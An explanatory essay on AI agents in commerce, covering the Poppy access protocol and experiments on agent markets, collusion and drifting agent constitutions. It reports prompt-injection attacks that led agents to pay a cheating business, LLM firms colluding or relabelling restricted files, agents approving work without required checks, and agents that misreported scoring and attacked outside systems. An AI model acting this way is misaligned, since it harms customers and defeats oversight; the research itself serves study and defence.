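A mandate covers one purchase. People also want agents to change bookings, return goods and check bank balances, which means working inside an account for months. An agent usually signs in with the customer's password, which lets it do anything the customer can. The Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, is meant to offer an option between full access and a complete ban. Meta and Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to companies, announced it on 6 October 2026, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

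The protocol's site, Personal Agent Protocol, uses the example of a customer whose jacket isn't warm enough. The customer's agent first reads a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address on the shop's website. The file lists how to reach the shop, how customers sign in and what kinds of access an agent may request. The agent can then act as a guest and ask the shop's agent about returns. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's page and chooses what the agent may do. The agent can act within those limits until the customer or the shop revokes its access.

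An agent can therefore do only what both the shop and the customer allow. If a shop lets agents view orders, change orders and edit addresses, but the customer approves only the first, the agent can only view orders. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the released version, describes how an airline could let any agent search for flights, show bookings only to agents whose users have signed in, and require the user's approval before a purchase.

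The options have become more detailed. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)*, from the independent tracker poppy.md, noted that the October draft let customers choose only between read-only and write access. An example in version 1.0 lists separate permissions for orders and addresses, explains each in a sentence, and marks changes to orders as irreversible. This detail should make a breach easier to recognise. It also gives customers more choices to make, and many will accept the recommended settings.

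The protocol is weak when an agent holds the customer's password, which a shop may allow for customers who don't want to sign in themselves. The agent could presumably ignore the protocol, open the ordinary website and act as the customer. The limits on the agent are much stronger if the customer signs in on the shop's page and the agent receives only a restricted token. Even then, the customer depends on the shop's servers to apply the restriction correctly on every page.

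### Who controls Poppy and who pays for mistakes

Protocols normally have to win over developers one at a time, but Poppy reached both shops and agents within weeks because a few large companies switched it on. Sierra released version 1.0 on 13 November, five weeks after the first public draft. By then it was active for everyone who used Muse and for every merchant on Shopify, according to Sierra's page *Bret Taylor*, which lists its co-founder's announcements. Shopify publishes the file automatically for merchants, and Muse looks for it on every site it visits.

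This kind of adoption is weak evidence that merchants agree with the rules, since a small shop on Shopify may have a Poppy file without its owner having heard of Poppy. The arrangement could end as suddenly as it began if Shopify or Meta preferred another standard, and both have alternatives. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) notes that Shopify and Stripe already support a rival protocol run by Visa. Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity, while Poppy deals with what the customer has allowed, so a shop could use both. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* reports that a closer competitor, PACT from the company Decagon, appeared on the same day as Poppy, and predicts that some of these protocols will merge or fall out of use.

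The rules can change quickly. Poppy went through four drafts in a month, as Lane (2026) noted in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. According to PyTorchKR's summary, three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury were still publishing files in version 0.4 on 17 November, and an agent built only for version 1.0 couldn't use them because the two versions are incompatible. Incompatible drafts are normal in a project this young, and it's better to break things before millions of people rely on them. But for at least a few days, the announcement that every Shopify merchant had Poppy was less useful to developers than it sounded.

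Sierra and Meta lead the protocol. Its Apache licence lets anyone copy and alter the text, but a copy that Muse and Shopify didn't recognise would be of little use. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, advises businesses to ask who governs the standard, who sets its default terms, and whether those terms can change without notice. He expects the profits to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. A company that sees sessions at many shops would also learn things about demand that no single shop can, and could use them for advertising or to charge different customers different prices. This may help explain Meta's interest in the protocol, though it doesn't mean the protocol is bad.

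Neely's remaining worry is liability. Poppy can establish who let the agent in, but it "does not, by itself, say who answers when the agent gets it wrong". Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were planned but not yet available when version 1.0 came out. Until they are added, a customer who disputes a purchase may have less evidence under Poppy than under a payment mandate. The early adopters have dealt with this by keeping people involved. Mercury sends a transfer only after the request has passed the account's approval policy, and Turkish Airlines' customers approve an upgrade before paying for it.

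### Terms and disputes

A customer and a shop can also disagree about which terms applied. Suppose a shop allows returns within 60 days when an agent reads its policy, then cuts this to 14 before the agent pays. A mandate that lists only the item and the price doesn't establish which return period applies. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, proposed a Legal Context Protocol for handling terms and disputes between agents' users and the businesses they buy from.

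Any rule of this kind has to establish which version of the terms the agent accepted, whether the customer had authorized it to accept them, and where complaints go. The version is easier to establish than the authority, since the shop could include a fingerprint of its terms in the basket that both sides sign, and any terms changed later would no longer match. A customer who asks for a jacket has plainly allowed the agent to agree to a price, but has probably not thought about giving up the right to go to court.

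Few people would sue over a $100 jacket, so arbitration could give buyers and sellers a quick, cheap way to settle disputes over small purchases, as Ostrom recommended. But arbitrators' decisions are hard to appeal, and their procedures often prevent customers from joining together in one case. An arbitration body also earns fees from the disputes it handles, so it benefits when more shops name it in their contracts. Customers would have more reason to trust the process if both they and the shops had a say in who runs it.

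### An experiment with market rules

Courts and protocols determine which agents can enter a market, and the way the market presents offers affects which of them do well. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market to study this. In a typical run, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had a list of requirements. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers, and paid for one. The researchers scored the result by the purchase's value to the customer minus its price.

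The strongest models came close to the best possible score only when the search tool returned the most suitable businesses, and they did worse with more realistic search. Showing agents more businesses didn't reliably help, because most agents contacted only a few regardless of how many they saw. The market's designers therefore influenced how well customers did without changing any customer's model.

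All the models also favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If an early offer is 10 times as likely to win as an equally good later one, it wins about 91% of contests between two businesses, and at 30 times it wins about 97%. Businesses would therefore have an incentive to spend money on faster servers, which would benefit customers little. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. Stock exchanges have long done something similar at the opening and close of trading, when they collect orders and match them all at once.

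The researchers also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards, claiming false popularity, or planting instructions in their messages to take over the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it planted instructions. The market rules were the same in each case, so the difference came from the models.

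The experiment therefore suggests that a rule on how to present offers can help customers whatever model they use, but that a weak model can still lose everything under rules that are safe for a stronger one. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to Dots or Muse, because the models tested date from 2025 and much more capable ones have since replaced them. It would be useful to know what happens when businesses adapt to a new rule, for example by submitting the same offer under ten names. Agents that set prices could also collude, which a rule about the order of offers wouldn't prevent.

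### Should the shop or the customer decide?

Shops have good reasons to want control. An agent that reads a planted instruction while signed in to a customer's account could order goods, change the delivery address or leak private data. The shop then has to deal with the refund and the angry customer, and it also bears the loss in many kinds of online card fraud. Judge Chesney's order rested partly on evidence that Comet sent private account data to Perplexity's servers. Goldman accepts that companies must be able to keep hostile traffic off their computers, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

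The case for open access is that customers have already decided to trust the agent. They may have chosen it because it compares prices at several shops or ignores advertising, which shops have a commercial reason to dislike. Neely warns businesses that agents which compare offers in seconds will weaken brands and loyalty, but those comparisons often save customers money. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. If a website could make any unwelcome visit a crime, it could use that power against visitors other than shopping agents.

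Most of the security concerns justify placing conditions on agents more than banning them. A shop can require an agent to identify itself, restrict what it can change, and ask the customer to confirm each payment. Poppy and signed mandates make all three practical. An operator that has these tools and still excludes every outside agent needs a better reason than the risk of fraud. Amazon's position is awkward because its own "Buy for Me" feature, launched in 2025, buys products for customers from other companies' websites.

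This argument has limits. A small shop that refuses all agents does little harm because its customers can easily go elsewhere, and the shop may not have the staff to investigate when something goes wrong. Refusing all agents does much more harm at a marketplace where many people do most of their shopping. Open protocols don't guarantee open access. Under Poppy, each company chooses which agents to allow, so a shop could admit Muse and turn away a hobbyist's agent that behaves just as well. A reasonable rule would require a large marketplace to apply the same published conditions to every agent, including its own, and to give the operator of an excluded agent a reason and a way to appeal.

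## A market experiment: written bans against enforced sanctions

Customers can overpay even on a marketplace that treats every agent fairly, because the sellers' agents may stop competing. Operators can ban collusion in an agent's instructions, but the agent may break the ban when collusion is profitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in a January 2026 paper. They put language models in charge of rival firms in a simulated market and compared a written ban with automatic warnings and fines.

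### Why two firms would rather produce less

The market follows Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms make the same product for $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If they make x and y units, the first firm's profit is (100 − x − y − 10)x, or (90 − x − y)x. For any given y, this profit is highest when x = (90 − y)/2. The other firm faces the same problem, so each firm's output is the best response to the other's only when both make 30 units. At this equilibrium the price is $40, and each firm earns $30 a unit on 30 units, or $900.

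A single owner of both firms would make 45 units in total, sell them at $55 and earn $2,025. If the two firms split that output, each earns $1,012.50, which is $112.50 more than by competing, and their customers pay $15 more per unit.

Each firm is tempted to cheat on this arrangement. If one firm keeps to 22.5 units, the other does best by making 33.75, which earns it about $1,139, or $126.56 more than its share. But if the first firm responds by going back to 30 units for good, the cheating firm earns $112.50 less than its share in every later round and is worse off overall by the second of them. Firms that expect to meet many times can therefore keep output low without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

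A regulator can remove the gain from collusion with a fine. If a colluding firm faces a fine of f dollars with probability q in each round, it earns $1,012.50 − qf on average. That is less than the $900 it would earn by competing whenever qf is more than $112.50. A regulator that catches collusion a quarter of the time needs a fine above $450. One that takes the firm's whole profit for the round needs to catch it only about one time in nine. If the regulator also mistakenly fines competing firms with probability e, the incentive to compete weakens and the condition becomes (q − e)f > $112.50.

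### The same market under three regimes

The experiment has two firms and two products, A and B. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units a round. With two products, the firms can also divide the market by each selling only one. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided the market without any instruction to collude. Pierucci and colleagues set out to reproduce that result and then suppress the collusion.

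A language model runs each firm. In every round it receives up to 30 rounds of prices, outputs, profits and market shares, along with plans and observations it wrote for itself earlier. The models cannot send each other messages.

In the ungoverned regime, the model receives a prompt to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no section on governance. The second regime adds a prompt constitution, a fixed notice that prohibits coordinating output with competitors, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to a rival. The notice includes a warning that decisions "may be monitored", but nobody punishes a breach. In the third regime, a governance graph replaces this notice.

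### How a governance graph works

A governance graph is a published list of the positions a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, and the evidence needed for each move. A firm starts as active, meaning in good standing. The system can warn an active firm but can't suspend it straight away.

| Position | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
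| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Several clean rounds, or a credit earned by them |
| Credited | A short period of restored standing | Return to active |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A program called the Oracle looks for breaches using fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for four signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. When the signs are strong enough, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.

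The published rules then determine which move to request, given the case and the firm's current position. A second program, the Controller, carries out the move if the graph permits it and any waiting period has passed. Nobody has any discretion once a run starts. The Controller logs every requested move, including those it refuses, with the evidence, the timing and any penalty. It can add entries but not change old ones. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules, so an auditor can check that the Controller applied the version published at the start.

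Both firms receive a notice every round about their own standing and their rival's. In round 25 of one run, the notice to a firm controlled by GPT-5 Mini showed that the firm was losing 100% of its profits, had paid $3,028.20 in penalties so far, and needed two clean rounds for relief. The notice also included advice to diversify.

### What happened to market division

Pierucci and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

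Lin and colleagues measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, relative to the competitive equilibrium. In their market, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, so some specialisation is normal. The coefficient of variation, used earlier for the timing of Moltbook posts, is 0.27 for those two outputs, compared with 0.88 for a firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. They combined specialisation and dominance into a scale from 0 to 4. A run gets the top grade, severe, if a firm's specialisation is more than 2.5 times the competitive level or if dominance is high enough.

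| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe runs | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph cut severe runs from 45 to 5. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of results, was 1.28 compared with no governance and 1.21 compared with the ban. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 large.

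Runs by the same pair of models resemble one another, so the 90 runs give less information than 90 independent trials would. A more cautious test counts each of the six pairs once. The average grade fell in all six. If the graph had no effect, each pair's average would be equally likely to rise or fall, and all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 of 64 cases), which is the lowest probability this test can give with six pairs.

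The ban had a small effect on average but larger effects on some models. It lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so using a variety of models may not prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) extends the question to markets of four firms that compete on price.

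The enforced sanctions did not deter every violation. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The first sanction took effect around round 5. The agents earned only 30 credits in all. Firms under review were told that penalties might follow but not how large they would be, so the agents may have learned more from paying fines than from anticipating them.

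### Dividing a market is not the same as overcharging

The grades measure how firms divide production, not the price customers pay. Lin and colleagues found that their agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms do this with different main products, they put 85 units of each on the market, at $57.50. Competing firms would sell about 73 units of each at $63.33. Customers would therefore pay less in the market graded as severely collusive.

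The profits also raise doubts about the supposed collusion. Ungoverned firms together earned about 28 times what they would have earned in one competitive round. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiment, they would have earned much more by competing.

The scale can also miss collusion. Suppose both firms cut their output of each product to a quarter below the competitive level, to 35 and 20 units. The price rises to $72.50, and each firm earns about $1,590 a round instead of $1,440. Specialisation and market shares don't change, so the run gets a grade of 0. The Oracle might detect this if both firms made the cut in the same round, but probably not if they took turns. Because the Oracle and the grades rely on the same measures, the graph would appear to have stopped the collusion if firms switched to this strategy. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds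 may encourage gaming.

High prices or divided markets can also arise without any firm punishing another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running markets, forced one agent to cheat for a single round in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In a true cartel, the rival retaliates. Among the prompted language models they tested in a pricing game, only one in nine retaliated. Most cartel-like results came from simple habits that took little account of the market.

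The Cournot agents may likewise have concentrated on the product they made more cheaply, without colluding. In that case the fines acted as a tax on specialisation and didn't break up a cartel. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that agents changed the conduct the fines targeted, but it doesn't establish that customers were better off.

### Whether written bans always fail

The comparison between the ban and the graph doesn't isolate the effect of fines. Firms under the graph faced fines, but they also received notices every round about their standing and how to improve it, while firms under the ban read the same general text each time. Testing a regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from information. The researchers also tried several versions of the graph in pilot runs before choosing one for the main experiment, but they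 don't describe testing different wordings of the ban.

Other experiments from 2026 found that written bans can work. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that GPT-5-mini responds to an instruction to avoid collusion when firms set prices. In the Cournot experiment, the same model's market division got worse under the ban. A ban on high prices may be easier to follow than one on specialising, since a firm with one cheaper product should specialise somewhat even when it competes.

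The effect of a written ban also depends on the model. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. A small DeepSeek model charged $1.67 without a ban and $1.90 with one, but its profits fell, so the increase seems to reflect confusion more than profit-seeking. GPT-5.4 charged $1.55 without a ban and $1.47, the competitive price, with a one-sentence ban in its prompt.

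*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a different setting in which the wording of a rule made a large difference. An agent had to decide whether to send a confidential file to an outside specialist who would do a better job. It broke the file's restrictions in 46 of 384 trials with no governance, 27 with a short written rule, and none with a detailed one. The detailed rule specified that converting or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions.

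In the same study, an enforcement program that checked the file's current label let through 22 violations because some agents relabelled the file first. A program that checked the original restriction let through none, although agents tried to break the rule in 51 trials. A good written rule therefore did better than a badly designed enforcement program. The result also gives some support for writing specific rules, at least where agents could otherwise misread what a rule covers.

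### When fines fail

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closest to a replication, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in a pricing game. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, firms with the more collusive of two prompts scored 0.57. A warning that the market was monitored lowered the score to 0.24, and penalties that grew with overcharging lowered it to 0.08. The ranking matches the Cournot result, though each version had only seven runs. The agents never saw the penalty formula, only their reduced profits, so a fine can apparently work without a published rule.

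In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a language model acted as a "Warden" that decided how much to fine each firm, and the fines had little effect. With two firms, excess profits fell from 44% to 39% of the monopoly gain, well within the margin of error, and with three firms they rose. But the Warden was instructed to fine as little as possible, and its fines averaged 3–5% of profits. In the one-product example, a firm that splits the monopoly output would have to lose more than 11% of its profit on average before competing became more profitable. The Warden's fines were well below that threshold, so their failure fits the theory. The result is also a reason not to give an enforcer a goal that conflicts with enforcement.

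Penalties may also come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule required them to see a complete record before approving anything, but the record was always too long to send. They earned points for correct verdicts, so they soon began approving work without the record. Cahyono then added a 10-point penalty for each such approval. Pairs using GPT-6-Luna still approved each other's work in 66% of rounds, compared with 83% without the penalty, and pairs using two other models hardly changed.

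The size of the penalty explains part of this. It only cancelled the 10 points for a correct approval, so an agent gained almost nothing by returning to the rule. Naming the violation in a message also lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the other models stayed above 80%. Letting agents send the full record worked much better. In the next rounds Cahyono planted faulty work, and the formerly colluding agents approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. It is therefore worth checking whether agents can follow the rule before raising fines.

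### A controller that nobody could capture

The Cournot experiment measured compliance under conditions that would be rare in an open agent ecosystem. The Controller was a program outside the market, with no profits and no owner who competed with the firms. It could see each firm's entire output. Amazon, by contrast, sells products on the marketplace it polices, and regulators often have to go to court to get a company's figures.

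The firms could not leave, change their names or send in new agents. Open entry would let operators escape fines by taking new identities, but can also help customers. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% above it with three, but only 3% above it with five. When Garra added a third seller that set its prices at random around the competitive level, the other two completely stopped overcharging.

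New participants don't always end collusion, however. Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding pair with a fresh agent running a different model. When the points continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Expelling one offender may achieve little if the other stays and collusion is still rewarded.

The agents had little opportunity to learn how to beat the monitor, because they kept notes within a run but carried nothing over to the next. Operators with money at stake would keep refining their agents' instructions, and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents whose prompts improved over several rounds of testing colluded more steadily. Operators could also write instructions aimed at just meeting the graph's thresholds. For example, a fined firm can qualify for relief once concentration falls to 0.65 on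 an index that runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. A firm with 77% of a product's sales would just meet that test, although its competitive share would be about 64%.

The models in the experiment also date from 2025. GPT-5.4's response to a plain ban suggests that newer models may need less policing, but they may also be better at finding strategies that a fixed detector misses. The 2026 experiments don't show which effect is larger.

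The experiment can't show whether a governance graph would endure, because the researchers fixed the rules for each run and gave the firms no way to amend or replace them. Firms under the graph had a motive to change the rules, since they earned 16% less than ungoverned firms, partly because of the fines. In an open market, their operators could have lobbied for lower fines or moved to a marketplace without any.

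## Simulated economies whose rulebooks evolve

Unlike the firms in the Cournot experiment, agents in an open ecosystem can copy, edit and discard their instructions. A rule may therefore disappear without being repealed if agents that follow it multiply more slowly than agents that don't. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) models this process as a farming game in which humans write the agents' initial principles and then lose all control. The question is whether the agents will keep providing for the humans.

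### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. After planting, each farm meets a random farm of the other kind. If both agree to trade, they combine their crops into beer; otherwise, neither gets any. Each farm then splits its beer between giving it to humans and investing it in expansion. Some farms die every round. Farms take over the vacant land with probability proportional to what they invested in expansion, and each new farm starts with its parent's principles.

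A farm that gives beer to humans therefore leaves fewer descendants. Suppose all trades go through, half the farms give away half their beer, and the rest keep everything. The generous farms make a third of the total investment, so they win about a third of the vacant land. If 40% of farms die each round, the generous farms' share of the population falls from 50% to about 43% in one round (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 33%).

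In some models of human evolution, generosity survives because generous groups outgrow selfish ones. Generosity to humans doesn't help Chassang's farms grow, because the humans give nothing back. The humans can't retaliate either. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have some protection because a boycott can't work without them, but no farm needs a human to make beer. Only other farms can defend the humans' share, and only by refusing to trade.

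### Four kinds of farm

| Type | Gives beer to humans | Trades with |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Always | Everyone |
| Enforcer | Always | Farms that give |
| Norm enforcer | Always | Farms that give and are just as selective |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Only when its own type is common | Its own type when that type is common, otherwise everyone |

Chassang proves that neither a population of altruists nor one of enforcers is stable against rare mutants (Proposition 1). Altruists lose to any farm that stops giving, because nobody refuses to trade with it. Enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, but they don't check whether a partner also enforces. A farm that gives and trades with anyone therefore does as well as an enforcer, and better once there are selfish partners to trade with. Such farms can spread until too few enforcers are left to hold back the selfish ones. Adding a rule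 to trade only with enforcers doesn't solve the problem, because nobody enforces the new rule. A wholly selfish population is stable, because a newcomer that gives beer away grows more slowly, and one that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

Norm enforcers close this gap by refusing any partner that lacks one of their rules, including this refusal rule. A farm that drops any rule can then trade only with others like itself. Suppose selfish farms make up a share u of the population and norm enforcers give away half their beer. A norm enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability 1 − u and then invests half the beer, for an average of 0.5(1 − u). A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so it invests u on average. Norm enforcers grow faster when u is below 1/3, so a few selfish mutants die out (Proposition 2).

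But mutations keep happening, and the same formula favours selfish farms in the long run. Selfish farms can take over once they exceed a third of the population, whereas norm enforcers need two-thirds to recover. For Proposition 3, Chassang calculates how much time a finite population spends in each state when mutations are rare but never stop and farms are replaced one at a time.

Take N = 10 farms, with norm enforcers giving away a share s = 0.5. When k farms are selfish, their number is (1 − s)(N − k)/k times as likely to fall as to rise. With one selfish farm the ratio is 4.5, so it will probably disappear. With four it is 0.75, and the selfish farms have the advantage. Combining the ratios for every k gives the chance that a single mutant's type takes over the whole population:

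- A selfish mutant among norm enforcers succeeds with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1) = 1/1.5⁹, or about 2.6%.
- A norm enforcer among selfish farms succeeds with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1) = (1/3)⁹, or about 0.005%.

Selfish takeovers are 512 times as likely as the reverse, so in the long run norm enforcers dominate the population only 1/513 of the time (about 0.2%). If the norm were less demanding and the farms gave away 10% of their beer, norm enforcers would dominate about 28% of the time.

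The proposition is a better explanation of why a collapse is hard to reverse than of why it happens quickly. With 100 farms, a lone selfish mutant would have less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking over, so if mutations really were rare, norm enforcers could last longer than any experiment.

Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid the trap by never growing more slowly than selfish farms. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and give nothing. Once they reach half the population, they refuse outsiders, but they start giving only when their share reaches a higher threshold. If they eventually give half their beer, that threshold must be at least two-thirds, because at exactly two-thirds a pragmatic farm that gave half would invest 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as a selfish farm. Under these conditions, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time in the long run (Proposition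 4). In a numerical check, Chassang has pragmatic farms refuse outsiders from 50%, start giving at 85% and give in full from 95%. By the formula, a population of ten farms is then entirely pragmatic about 99% of the time.

Humans pay for this resilience, because they get no beer from pragmatic farms whenever those farms make up less than 85% of the population.

### What happened when language models ran the farms

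Chassang also ran the game with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each farm had a prompt constitution of up to ten principles, which was also its only memory from one round to the next. Each round, the farm chose between two of six kinds of seed. Five kinds yielded between 1 and 5 units, and the farm had to discover which yielded more. The sixth kind, rotten seeds, yielded nothing. The farm therefore had to fit both its notes on seeds and its principles about humans within the ten-principle limit.

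All 100 farms in a run started with the same constitution. Altruists had to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also had to refuse any partner that didn't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers had a further rule against partners that lacked their own rules for selecting partners, "including a rule like this one".

The pragmatic constitution was milder than the theory. Farms returned half their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% if not. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% of all beer in the previous round. Otherwise they required only that a partner return some beer. The 40% trigger is well placed because, in the two-type model, the share of beer reaching humans falls to 40% exactly when selfish farms reach a third of the population, the point at which norm enforcers start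 to lose.

After each round, the model revised every constitution based on what had just happened. Before each revision, each farm had a 25% chance of having the model rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch. Forty farms died per round. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up evolution and save money. Each constitution had ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic |
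|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Units sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Total beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99.1% | 91.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

The humans' share declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6% for altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers. The pragmatic farms gave humans a larger share than the enforcers and norm enforcers did at every point. The constitutions' wording drifted gradually. Many still mentioned humans late in the runs, but their commitments grew weaker, acquired conditions, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds.

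Punishing a farm by refusing to trade with it reduces output, because both farms lose the beer they would have made. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share of their beer than enforcers did, but they produced 17% less, so humans received almost the same amount from each. If norm enforcers had matched the enforcers' output, the same share would have given humans about 4,200 units. The pragmatic farms completed no more trades than norm enforcers, but they gave away more of what they made.

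Farms also kept refusing partners after the refusals had stopped serving their purpose. Late in the runs, farms that gave humans very little still turned down a significant share of trades. An observer who saw only the refusals might conclude that the norm was still working well.

The ranking was the same in a second set of runs with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, where the humans' share rose from 16.9% under the altruist constitution to 34.4% under the pragmatic one. The advantage of norm enforcers over plain enforcers is much less certain. The difference in beer sent to humans was far from statistically significant with gpt-6-luna, and in single runs with gpt-5-mini it changed sign depending on how the model chose which principle to overwrite.

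### Selection or careless editing

Overwriting, as well as selection, could explain the decline. Each round, any given slot has a 2.5% chance (0.25 × 1/10) of being overwritten. Even if generous and selfish farms grew equally fast, only about 8% of farms would still have their original sharing rule after 100 rounds (0.975¹⁰⁰), unless later edits restored it. Chassang reports no run without selection, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from farms losing to selfish competitors and how much came from the model overwriting their rules.

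The same problem affects the comparison between constitutions. The altruist constitution mentions humans only once, so a single edit can remove the commitment. An enforcer that loses its sharing rule still has a rule about what its partners owe humans, which may remind the model to share. The pragmatic constitution mentions humans several times, and its farms also see how much beer humans got each round. Some of its success may therefore come from repetition and reminders, just as regular notices may have helped the governance graph. A constitution that stated the sharing rule five times and enforced nothing would be a useful comparison.

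*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did include a condition without selection. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and only their system prompts differed. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for output length but neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working through a sum takes more text, so selection for shorter output removed the working, which made the answers less accurate. The agents didn't know how the market paid and got no feedback, so they can't have planned these changes.

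When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under fines. Rewriting alone may therefore push prompts in a particular direction, and that direction is unknown in Chassang's simulation.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes installing alignment from sustaining it. In its model, once humans stop penalising misaligned systems, alignment disappears in the long run if it brings no reproductive advantage and a fully self-directed type is present. If that type is absent, selection can't create it, so it has to come from another source, which in the farming game is the editing step.

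Designers could therefore restrict what agents may edit. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code and prompts but can't delete or demote the first five principles of its constitution. A locked sharing rule would have protected Chassang's farms from careless edits, but it wouldn't stop someone in an open ecosystem from adding an agent that never had the rule.

Restoring the original text after drift may not be enough either. In a pilot described in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent's changed behaviour largely persisted after researchers restored its original self-description, perhaps because it kept the memories it had formed under the edited one. An operator may have to clear the agent's memory as well.

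Drift can also spread between agents without reproduction. Chassang sees this in the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents passed on their aims and mistakes through a shared message board. One agent left notes that misdescribed how its evaluators scored the task, and a later agent with the same task accepted them. Another agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, but that it should continue because its peers were doing it.

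### Reading a partner's constitution

Every kind of enforcement in the farming game depends on knowing what sort of farm is asking to trade. According to the paper's main text, farms see each other's constitutions, but according to its appendix, they see a structured summary of whether the partner commits to sharing, what percentage it promises, and how selective it is. In either case the information is accurate, so a selfish farm can't display a norm enforcer's constitution while following a different one.

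The theory behind this kind of transparency comes from games between computer programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that in the classical version each program can read its opponent's exact code, and that researchers apply the same idea to company bylaws and national constitutions. Programs with different code can behave identically, so a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will reject many good partners.

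In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced the code with ordinary prose. Each of nine strategies was a short document explaining when its owner would split a sum of money and when it would keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents in each pairing and applied the decider's strategy. The winning strategy shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept the money came last because only the unconditional sharer would share with it.

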